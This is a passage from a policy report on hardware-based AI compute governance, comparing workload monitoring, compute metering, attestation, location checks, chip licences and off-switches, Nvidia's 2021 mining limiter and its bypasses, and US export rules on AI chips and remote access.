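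A regulator could instead measure the GPU from outside. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a current probe on a GPU's power supply. The verifier owns the probe, while the operator keeps full control of the GPU and its software. The probe measures only current, but it can do so millions of times a second. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a similar probe to check whether a GPU is doing the work its operator has declared. It cuts the signal into five-second windows and describes each with 25 features that don't depend on the signal's overall strength. Neither method needs Nvidia's permission, but a large data centre would need many probes.

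In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) try another way of avoiding the manufacturer's counters. They infer how heavily a GPU is being used from timing and memory measurements, which remain available without trusted firmware.

### Compute metering

A cloud company already has a crude compute meter in its billing system. It knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can estimate

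FLOP used = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the customer's program achieves. *Governing Through the Cloud* calculates that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. This method works with any chip and any software, but it misses companies that own their chips. It also gives only an upper limit for a single training run, because the customer may have divided the time among many jobs.

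A meter on the chip could give a more exact figure and would also cover chips outside the cloud. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how it would work:

1. A counter on the chip records clock cycles, FLOP or some other measure of activity.
2. Protected software on the chip reads the counter.
3. The chip signs the reading with a private key that its owner cannot extract.
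4. The regulator checks the signature with the matching public key.

The H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and NVLink traffic. Ansari considers adapting them to be the cheapest but weakest of the proposed designs, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and software reads them through the firmware. The existing tools are also too slow for constant use. According to Rahman and Tajdari, reading detailed counters with Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Compute, adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-day job would take 13 to 54 days. A practical meter would need firmware that keeps running totals without stopping to examine each kernel, and that keeps counting in full confidential mode, in which Nvidia now turns the counters off.

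The choice of what to count affects the result. O’Gara and colleagues report an argument for clock cycles, which are easy to track and hard to falsify. But a chip uses up clock cycles even when its arithmetic units are waiting for data. Suppose a chip has a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> during a 30-day training run. It performs

4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

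A regulator who knew only the clock cycles would have to assume peak speed and would get 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, two and a half times the true figure. Counting FLOP directly avoids this error, but the regulator would have to decide whether a 4-bit multiplication should count as much as a 16-bit one.

If each chip performs 1.04 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in 30 days, a developer would need about 9,600 chips to reach the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in that time. The assumptions in *Governing Through the Cloud* imply about half that speed, so the developer would need 18,000 chips.

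A single chip's count could not show that such a run had crossed the threshold, because each chip would have done only about one ten-thousandth of the work. A chip that spent the month answering chatbot questions at the same speed would have done just as much, so a limit of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP on every chip would catch nearly every busy chip in the world. To apply the actual threshold, someone has to know which chips worked on the same model, add up their counts, and check that no chip is missing or counted twice. They also have to carry the total over if the developer pauses training and resumes it elsewhere.

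That information exists mainly in software above the chip. O'Gara and colleagues name three Nvidia products that have some of it: NCCL, the communication library; UFM, which manages the network; and DCGM, which monitors GPUs across a data centre. They doubt that regulators could rely on such software if the operator wanted to get around it. Moving the task down to the hardware is also a problem, because a server has information only about its own connections, not the whole cluster, and a network switch only about the devices plugged into it.

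One proposal is to encrypt all the traffic between chips. A chip could then exchange data only with chips that hold the right keys, and whoever issued the keys would know which chips belonged to the group. The H100 has encryption circuits for its connection to the host, but NVLink would probably need them as well. This is one reason metering a whole training run is a much bigger project than putting a counter on a chip.

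A proposal called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee) would add a "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that detects tampering. All instructions and data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor. It could count FLOP, record which data a developer used, and block work that breaks a rule. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

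FlexHEG would not depend on CUDA, and its designers recommend open-source security components so that outsiders can inspect them. But Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much FlexHEG would slow the chip. A B200 moves data over NVLink very quickly, and a processor that checks all of that data could easily become a bottleneck.

Ansari says on-chip metering and FlexHEG still need research and development. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from an American security think tank, estimated that leading chip companies could add adequate security in 18 months to four years. Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to become widespread. Useful coverage would therefore take five and a half to eight years from the day companies start serious work.

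### Attestation

Unlike on-chip metering, attestation is already a commercial product. Nvidia developed it mainly for customers who rent GPUs and want proof that the cloud company has not tampered with them. NVIDIA describes how its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses it:

1. A program on the host asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs the measurements with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia.
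3. The program sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The service does this daily or on request for Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Hopper GPUs can also produce signed reports in confidential mode, but Fleet Intelligence does not check their attestation.

A pass means the GPU is genuine and its firmware and settings match what Nvidia expects, but it does not identify the model the GPU is training. For evidence about the program, a verifier also needs a report from the host's CPU. Many server CPUs offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change. The CPU can sign a hash of the software in that area, which may be an entire virtual machine with the driver, PyTorch and the training program.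 The CPU can also check the GPU's report before sending the GPU any work. Together, the two reports show that a particular program ran on a particular kind of GPU with approved firmware.

Hashes do not show whether the purpose of a computation was allowed. Suppose two companies run the same training program, one on medical papers and the other on instructions for making weapons. If the program reads its data from a separate disk, both companies can produce identical hashes. A regulator could require them to attest to the data as well, but someone would still have to decide which data is acceptable. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) separates these two tasks in its design for governing AI agents. One part of the verifier attests to facts, such as how much compute an agent used, and another judges whether the agent's behaviour was harmful.

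For attestation, the driver's source code matters less than the reference values, which are the hashes of accepted software. A company can modify Nvidia's open kernel modules or write its own matrix library, but a verifier that accepts only known software will then reject the machine. A regulator can therefore use a layer of CUDA for control even though companies can replace it, by refusing reports from machines that have done so. But every legitimate update then needs a new accepted hash, and a company that writes its own kernels has to get them approved or find another way to prove its claim.

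Proof-of-training protocols could provide evidence about the computation itself. In a version Ansari describes, firmware periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights and records its hash. An inspector later picks two consecutive snapshots, repeats the training steps between them and checks that the result matches the second. The inspector repeats only a small sample of the training, but needs the developer's data, code and weights, and probably a computer that both sides trust. Small differences in rounding also complicate the comparison.

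Ansari rates attestation with today's commercial features as near-term, and says attestation that could withstand a hostile government needs research and development. Ansari also calls it a major limitation that Nvidia's confidential computing covers only one GPU at a time. That claim is based on an older source, which predicted that Nvidia's next generation would support several GPUs.

### Location checks

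Export controls depend on where a chip ends up, and a signed reply can provide evidence of that. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be nearby. In the usual proposal, servers at known locations, called landmarks, check the chip in four steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
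3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Other landmarks repeat the test, and the regulator works out the area that fits all the results.

If the reply takes *t* milliseconds and the chip needs at least *p* milliseconds to sign it, the distance is at most

*d* = 300 × (*t* − *p*) / 2 kilometres,

because light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. Suppose a company says that its GPUs are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. If a GPU replies in 5 milliseconds and needs 1 to sign, it is within 600 kilometres of Singapore. That rules out all of China.

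A slow reply proves much less. A 40-millisecond reply shows only that the GPU is within 5,850 kilometres, a range that includes most of China, but the GPU may still be in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network. A regulator could treat every chip that replies slowly as suspicious, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, but would have to deal with honest owners who have bad connections. Data centres that disconnect their machines from the internet for security could not take the test.

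The check needs a key inside the GPU and software that signs the reply quickly. Everything else can be ordinary networking software, because a host that delays the message only makes the chip look farther away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. He rates the software version as near-term. The H100 already has security functions that could support it.

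Nvidia has apparently tried something similar. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, says that Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software can estimate a GPU's location from the communication delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. The estimate is about as accurate as one based on an internet address, which usually identifies the right country but often the wrong town. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported that Nvidia had at that point demonstrated the function only in private and had not formally confirmed that the software could determine location.

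The software is now generally available as Fleet Intelligence, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's launch article describes a map of the customer's machines, grouped by the site where the customer enrolled them, but does not mention an independent location check. The program is open source and can only read data. Customers choose whether to install it, and a smuggler would choose not to. Fleet Intelligence can therefore help an honest company prove where its GPUs are, but it could reveal which GPUs are missing only if a regulator required such proof.

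### Licences that expire

Monitoring only tells a regulator about a violation. An operating licence would let the chip itself enforce a limit, much as some commercial software stops working when a subscription ends. "Offline licensing" means that the chip can check its licence without an internet connection. In the firmware version that O’Gara and colleagues describe:

1. The owner asks a licence provider, such as a regulator, for permission to use a particular chip.
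2. The provider issues a small file with the chip's identity number, a licence number and an amount of work, and signs it.
3. The chip's firmware checks the signature, makes sure that the file is for this chip, and rejects licence numbers it has already used.
4. The firmware counts down the permitted amount as the chip works.
5. When the amount reaches zero, the firmware slows or stops the chip until the owner supplies a new licence.

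Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, an American research institute, to slow unlicensed chips to 1 per cent of their normal speed. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would perform like a cluster of 100, so a 30-day training run would take more than eight years. Intel already sells a commercial version, Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra processor functions for customers who buy a licence.

A firmware licence would limit how much work a chip can do, whatever the purpose. Its main advantage is that it could be introduced quickly. CNAS suggests that companies could add early versions to exported chips with a firmware update, using security features the chips already have. Because the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, the owner could not run a version without the licence check. The weakness is that a single flaw in the firmware or the chip's security processor might unlock every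 chip of that type.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a design without that single point of failure. It would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a simple but essential piece of circuitry, such as a switch that directs data left or right. Each block would work independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
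2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the owner sends it to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs the number and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if it is valid, raises the allowance.
5. Every operation that passes through the block lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working.

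Nobody can use a licence twice, because the block requires a different random number each time. A chip with even a few dead switches would produce useless results, so an owner would have to defeat nearly all the blocks to run it without licences.

The extra circuitry is small. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors with the rest of the block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, and

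400 million / 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

of the transistors in an H100. Petrie's figure is therefore right, given the size of the block. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is too few once designers add protection against attacks that disturb the block's power supply or listen to its electrical signals. But even if each block had to be four times as large, the total would be only 2 per cent.

Other drawbacks may matter more. Petrie assumes two licences per block per day. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the authority would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. A group of ordinary servers could probably handle that, but the service would have to avoid long outages. Blocks could also have manufacturing defects. If one in a million did, about 1 per cent of chips would have at least one bad block and would be faulty unless the designers had included spares.

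The embedded design hardly depends on CUDA. Some software has to collect the random numbers and deliver the licences, but it does not have to be trustworthy, because it cannot forge a signature. But the design requires new chips, because a company can only send firmware to an H100 already in a data centre, not add the 10,000 circuits the design needs. Ansari rates both hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences as needing research and development.

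### Remote disablement

The kill switch people often imagine, a command sent to a chip, works only if the command reaches the chip. The chip's firmware could check the command's signature and then shut the chip down, but an owner can block the command by disconnecting the machine from the internet. Petrie argues that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown, shielded locations.

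Most serious proposals therefore use a licence that the authority can decline to renew. The chip stops working when its licence expires, so the owner cannot keep it running by cutting the connection. However, a stolen chip with a seven-day licence might keep working for up to a week. One-hour licences would stop it sooner, but a two-hour failure at the licence office would also stop the chips in every hospital and bank that used the same scheme.

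An authority could combine the licence with a location check and renew it only for chips shown to be in a permitted country. Ansari calls this region locking. A missed location check would then shut the chip down automatically instead of giving the authority a reason to investigate, so errors in the location estimate would do much more harm.

NVIDIA states that its GPUs have no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking technology. Ansari rates remote disablement as needing technical research and development, and as politically speculative because many countries would refuse to buy chips that a foreign authority could turn off.

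If inspectors have access to the data centre, they may not need a kill switch in the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten would prefer to put all AI chips covered by a treaty in monitored facilities, where the operator could cut the power to every chip from a single point. Cutting the power works with any chip and any software, but this arrangement does not cover chips in a building that nobody has found.

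### Which layer each control needs

The table compares the proposals, using Ansari's ratings for readiness. For another company's chips, that company's cooperation would replace Nvidia's.

| Mechanism | Layer that carries it out | Information available there | Readiness | Does it need Nvidia's cooperation? | Does it work with any software stack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute estimates from cloud bills | The cloud company's records | Number of chips and hours of use | Deployable | No | Yes |
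| Classification from NVML readings | Driver and firmware | Power, temperature, memory use and activity | Deployable if customers cooperate | Yes, to protect the readings | No, it needs Nvidia's driver |
| Classification from a current probe | A device outside the GPU | Electric current | Not rated separately | No | Yes |
| Metering with existing counters | Firmware, with cluster software to link the chips | FLOP, instructions and data traffic | Needs R&D | Yes | Counting could, but linking depends on the cluster's software |
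| FlexHEG | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure | All data entering and leaving the chip | Needs R&D | Yes, to build it into the product | Yes |
| Attestation | Keys and firmware in the GPU, with the CPU for evidence about programs | Firmware, settings and hashes of software | Near-term, or R&D for hostile settings | Yes | No, only with software the verifier accepts |
| Delay-based location checks | A key and firmware in the GPU | Time taken to reply | Near-term | Yes | Yes, above the firmware |
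| Offline licences in firmware | Firmware | Amount of work done | Needs R&D | Yes | Yes, above the firmware |
| Embedded off-switches | Circuits throughout the chip | Operations passing through each block | Needs R&D | Yes, in new chips | Yes |
| Shutdown by remote command | Firmware, reached through the host | Whether a valid command has arrived | Needs R&D, politically speculative | Yes | No, the host has to deliver the command |
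| Cutting a facility's power | The building's electricity supply | None needed | Not rated separately | No | Yes |

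## Would a restriction placed in drivers or firmware hold?

In 2021 Nvidia slowed some gaming cards when their owners used them to mine cryptocurrency. It tied the restriction to the driver, the firmware and the chip, and people with a strong financial motive spent about a year trying to remove it. This is the best public evidence of how well a software restriction on GPUs withstands owners who don't want it.

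### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Miners of some digital currencies earn coins by repeating a calculation called hashing as fast as they can. GPUs suited the hashing for Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, and by early 2021 miners were competing with gamers for scarce graphics cards. Knight's *Nvidia beta driver removes GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining limiter* cites a calculator that put the profit from one RTX 3070 card at more than $180 a month.

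On 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced Nvidia's response. The new card's driver would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by around 50 per cent. Miners could buy a separate range of Nvidia cards without display outputs.

Bryan Del Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, said the next day that this was "not just a driver thing". A "secure handshake" tied the driver to the chip and to the BIOS, the firmware stored on the card. Nvidia also said that going back to an older driver would not restore full speed, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060* pointed out that the limit did not affect cards Nvidia had already sold, because their owners could keep a driver without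 it.

In March a rumour spread that Chinese miners had broken the limit. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) traced it to a screenshot showing a different currency, which the limit did not cover. Kristy-Leigh Minehan, a mining expert, told the site that a bypass would require one of Nvidia's private keys and that only an Nvidia employee could do it.

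Less than three weeks after the RTX 3060's launch, Nvidia accidentally released a bypass for the card's Ethereum mining limiter. A test version of its driver for developers let most RTX 3060 cards mine at full speed. Nvidia explained that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but miners no doubt had copies by then, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter*.

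Nvidia put the same limit on other cards in the series. Outside programmers gradually recovered some of the lost speed, and one mining program reached 70 per cent of the full rate. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach proprietary data leaked online* reports that the group's ransom demands included an end to the mining limit. Lapsus$ later told Nvidia to make its drivers open source. Nvidia refused to remove the limit. It confirmed that the hackers had stolen proprietary information and employee credentials, and CPO Magazine puts the number of employees affected at 71,000.

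Later in 2022, software from the mining company NiceHash raised the RTX 3080 Ti from about 85 million hashes per second to its full speed of 117 million. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that the unlock had taken "a full year". A couple of RTX 3060 owners said the software did nothing for their cards. Ethereum ended mining that September, so Nvidia did not have to defend the limit after that.

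### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

The limit did cost miners money while it lasted. If 1,000 cards each earned $180 a month, halving their speed would cost their owner at least $90,000 a month. A year's delay could be valuable to a government that wants to hold up one dangerous training run, but it would be much less useful for a treaty that has to last for decades.

Some supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms use the mining limit as a precedent. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* lists it among rules that standard hardware security already enforces. The precedent is mixed. The first bypass was a driver that Nvidia itself had released, so the signature checks may have worked as designed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* called the episode an example of software security being only as strong as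 its weakest link.

Nvidia could limit the damage from such a mistake on its data-centre chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, points to an Nvidia document that lists rollback protection among the H100's features. The chip stores the lowest firmware version it may run, and that number can only go up. Suppose the minimum is 5, and Nvidia releases a version 7 that accidentally lacks a restriction, then fixes the mistake in version 8. A chip that has installed version 8 and raised its minimum to 8 can no longer run version 7, but a chip whose minimum is still 5 can run it indefinitely.

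The mining limit was also harder to enforce than some AI controls would be. The driver had to distinguish Ethereum mining from everything else a gaming card might do, and miners could switch to a currency the limit did not cover. A licence that covers all use of a chip does not need to recognise particular workloads, so Petrie thinks the firmware for it would probably be simpler. A rule against only training would again require distinguishing one workload from others.

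Data-centre chips have fewer owners, most of them large companies that depend on Nvidia for support and future supplies. These companies have more to lose from breaching a contract than an anonymous miner does. But a government that wants to build a forbidden AI system would have far more money and expertise than the mining companies had. So the mining case is a better guide to how a software restriction can fail than to how long one on AI chips would last.

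### Toolkit, firmware or circuits

A government that wanted to restrict AI chips could ask Nvidia to put the restriction in the CUDA toolkit and its libraries, in the driver and signed firmware, or in new circuits.

| | CUDA toolkit and libraries | Signed driver and firmware | Dedicated circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of deployment | The next toolkit release | About a year, on an optimistic estimate | About 4 to 8 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development |
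| Chips already sold | Covered, if owners install the new version | Covered, if owners install the new version | Not covered |
| Can the owner decline? | Yes, by keeping old software or using other tools | Yes on chips already sold, but not on new ones if Nvidia blocks older firmware | No, except by using older chips or another company's |
| Dependence on Nvidia's signing keys | None, and so no protection from them | Complete | Little or none, but the licensing authority's keys become critical |

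Nvidia could add a restriction most quickly in the toolkit, but it would stop almost nobody who wanted to avoid it. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) see producing evidence as a better use for software. Attestation can help prove that a developer ran an approved program, but it cannot prevent the developer from running a different one the next day.

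Firmware is a compromise between speed and strength. Petrie estimated that engineers could build a first version of a firmware licence in three months and a sturdier one in six, though the time needed depends on chip details that Nvidia does not publish. Nvidia could load the firmware onto new chips at the factory and set a minimum version so that owners could not go back to an older one.

Owners of chips already in use would need a reason to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could require it by law, or make it a condition of favourable treatment when a company next applies to buy chips. Nvidia could also make it a condition of the warranty. The chip could then produce a signed report showing that its minimum version had been raised. These incentives should work well on a large cloud company, but a smuggler has no warranty or export licence to lose. Owners who refuse the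 update may still get new features for a while, because Nvidia's compatibility package lets new CUDA programs run on old drivers.

A firmware licence also depends on two secret keys, the regulator's for signing licences and Nvidia's for signing firmware. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue licences, and a thief with Nvidia's could sign firmware that doesn't require one. A dishonest employee with access to Nvidia's release process might get such firmware signed without taking the key. This makes the 2022 break-in worrying, because the thieves had already named the restriction they wanted removed.

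Dedicated circuits would remove the dependence on Nvidia's firmware key. In Petrie's design for embedded off-switches, the circuits contain only a public key, so taking a chip apart reveals no secret key. But someone who stole the authority's private keys could still license every chip. The proposed remedy is to split the keys among several organisations and use different keys for different batches of chips.

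The main drawback of new circuits is the wait. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add them to all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They base the second figure on how quickly newer Nvidia chips have overtaken older ones in total computing power. If companies bought new chips more slowly, the old ones would stay useful for longer.

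Petrie and Aarne also consider adding hardware to machines that companies already own, such as a network card, which carries data between servers and can read the GPU's memory. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia's large systems, so another company could probably build a version that checks what the GPU is doing. This would be faster than redesigning the GPU and would need less help from Nvidia. But the owner has to let someone install the card, and can remove it more easily than a circuit inside the chip.

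### What does hardware add?

Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, argues that advocates of hardware mechanisms must show what hardware adds over software or firmware. New circuits would take years to arrive and would not cover chips already sold, and Nvidia could not fix a mistake in them with an update. If a firmware licence or a cloud company's records were enough, a government would have little reason to wait for new circuits.

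Supporters of dedicated hardware reply that the cheaper options would not survive a serious attack. IFP, an American think tank, argues in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that monitoring is open to many low-cost forms of tampering unless its security rests on the hardware. In theory, developers could use cryptography instead of trusted chips to prove what they had computed, but IFP considers this far too expensive for AI.

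Petrie adds an argument about numbers. Firmware has single points of failure, such as the moment when the chip checks a signature. Someone with physical access may be able to disturb the chip at that moment so that it accepts firmware it should reject. Suppose an attacker instead has to defeat the 10,000 circuits of an embedded off-switch and succeeds with each one 99.9 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of unlocking the whole chip is

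0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.000045,

or about one chip in 22,000.

The calculation fails if all the circuits share a design flaw, because one attack would defeat them all. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use no cryptography. That would help, but engineers would have more designs to test before manufacture.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more sceptical of putting the control on the AI chip at all. If the same chip runs the AI system and checks it, a security improvement may delay the whole product, which gives the manufacturer a commercial reason to avoid making it. Without a major effort, which could mean replacing millions of insecure chips, the paper expects such controls to have unfixable design flaws. Few people are building the more ambitious alternatives, either. *Can hardware save us from software*, a post on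 the forum LessWrong, reports that FlexHEG, the proposal for a separate guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure, received about $4 million in late 2024 and produced an early prototype, but had no active projects when the post appeared.

Heim's challenge is hard to answer in general because how much protection hardware adds depends on who wants to remove the restriction. Hardware adds little against a cloud company that follows the law, but a great deal against a government that has seized a data centre.

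### Levels of opposition

CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, a chip's owner might use an easy loophole but is unlikely to attack the chip itself. In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner will cheat if it expects to get away with it. In an openly adversarial setting, the owner doesn't care whether it is caught.

A restriction in firmware should hold against most minimally adversarial owners. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid fees or reporting to look for weak firmware checks, flaws in the licence software or ways to disguise their work. Existing techniques can, in principle, counter these attempts. But the H100's security features do not protect the GPU itself against physical attack.

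Tamper evidence is most useful against covert adversaries. A tamper-evident chip only has to show that somebody tried to alter it, not resist every attempt as a tamper-proof chip would. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI chips and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. On this view, a restriction has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and leave traces when a government cheats.

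This works better for AI than for many other things because a large training run needs thousands of chips. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and has tampered with 1,000 of them. An inspector examines 50 at random, and the seals reveal any tampering. The chance that all 50 are clean is about

0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.005,

so the inspector catches the company more than 99 per cent of the time. If the company had tampered with only ten chips, the inspector would probably miss them, but ten chips would not get it very far.

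*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* gives the condition for deterrence as

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

Inspection makes tampering more likely to be caught, but governments have to impose the penalties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but warns that they also need enforcement. Methods for revealing tampering include seals, special packaging and video surveillance. Petrie and Aarne note that data centres already have cameras. They say some Cold War seals could apparently be broken, but think it would be difficult to open a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

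Tamper evidence does nothing against an open adversary, such as a government that leaves a treaty and expels the inspectors. To stop one, the chip would have to disable itself before anyone could remove the restriction. A few small security devices already have this protection. Petrie and Aarne count four on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under an American government standard. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although somebody did break an older IBM device. Nobody outside government knows whether they would withstand a well-funded state laboratory. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out far more heat than these devices do.

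Even a state laboratory would struggle to alter enough chips one at a time. Ansari therefore sees a more serious danger in a government inserting a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect an entire production run. Seals would not reveal the weakness, because it would already be in the chip when the manufacturer sealed it.

CNAS proposes starting with firmware licences on exported chips, then moving to tamper-evident chips and finally to tamper-proof ones. Petrie suggests using the same licence format for firmware and later circuits, so that regulators would not have to start again. This seems a reasonable answer to Heim for export controls, provided that governments do not treat the first stage as the final one, since a chip sold to an open adversary under a firmware licence cannot gain new circuits later.

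### What honest users would pay

Every restriction can also stop someone who has done nothing wrong. Suppose each chip wrongly halts once in ten years. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would have two or three false stops a day on average, and a training run may have to pause each time until the operator replaces or restarts the chip. A restriction for large clusters therefore needs a far lower error rate per chip than one for a single gaming card.

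Licences also cause problems. Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which would last just under seven days at 1.7 gigahertz. In the simplest version, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence, so a restart after one day would waste nearly six days. The chip must also record each used licence in memory that nobody can reset, and it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. At one bit per licence, 100 bits would last under two years with weekly licences and more than eight with monthly ones, but monthly licences would slow the response to theft.

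Extra hardware costs money too. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in typical circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations demanded it and 20 per cent with high-level support. For a $10 billion data centre, those increases would be $100 million to $200 million, $500 million and $2 billion respectively.

A function that can stop a chip also gives attackers a new target. In Petrie's design, someone who destroyed every copy of the licensing keys would permanently disable all the chips that depend on them. A long network failure could stop the chips temporarily. The proposed safeguards are backups in different places, licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage devices. A flaw in a monitor that can read the GPU's memory could also let a thief copy a company's model.

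Even a monitor that works properly may reveal more than its owner would like, because records of power use, location or network traffic can give away business plans. Ansari sees a basic conflict between perfect privacy and perfect verification. FlexHEG would reduce this conflict by checking the data locally and issuing only a signed statement that the developer had followed a rule. CNAS likewise maintains that on-chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor back doors.

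Customers would still have to trust that a licence check does nothing else. Nvidia's firmware is closed, so an outside auditor would have difficulty confirming this, and some foreign governments already suspect American chips of containing hidden functions. Petrie and Aarne propose a small processor with a published design, or three processors from different manufacturers that decide by a two-thirds vote. However, publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available ways of checking this and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. One partial check is to cut apart randomly chosen finished chips and compare images of their circuits with the published design.

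## What power does CUDA give Nvidia and governments?

Nvidia controls which firmware its chips accept, and the United States government restricts where Nvidia may sell them. The government could try to control chips abroad through Nvidia's software, but its export rules have so far barely restricted CUDA. They apply to chips, the computers that contain them and, since November 2026, some ways of renting them.

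### What American export rules cover

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of products that need an export licence for some or all destinations. In the government's online text, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026), entry 4A090 covers computers with advanced AI chips, and entry 4D090 covers software "specially designed" or modified for the "development" or "production" of those computers. Base's *ECCN 3D001* gives similar wording for software that helps develop or produce the chips themselves.

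A program for laying out a chip's circuits fits that description. CUDA is for operating a finished chip, which is classed separately as "use" under export law. When officials want an entry to cover software for use, they include that word, as they did in 4D994, a much more loosely controlled entry for less powerful computers. The entries written for AI chips therefore appear not to cover ordinary CUDA.

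Some parts of the platform may still need a licence. The list covers encryption software connected with AI chips, which could include a driver or firmware with encryption functions. NVIDIA told one customer that Aerial CUDA Accelerated RAN, its software for mobile phone networks, is "EAR99", the label for products that come under American export law but have no entry on the list. The toolkit and the driver may be classified differently. Even EAR99 software needs a licence for embargoed countries and for companies on the Entity List, the government's blacklist. Open-source software that anyone may copy, such as PyTorch, is generally outside the rules.

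In a 2024 rule, BIS clarified its controls on keys that unlock software tools. If governments introduced expiring licences for AI chips, BIS could perhaps regulate the licence files in a similar way.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in another country over the internet. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, restricts this. Exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will use their AI chips to supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies to a data centre that takes on such customers later. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing access to future exports.

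According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. For each chip, this is

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

A B200 does 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as 36,000 towards the limit, which allows about 333 of these chips. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would take more than a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Training in 8-bit numbers could halve that time. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips among its own linked data centres, because the rule adds them together. A customer could apparently still rent from several unconnected operators, but would have trouble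 using their chips for a single training run.

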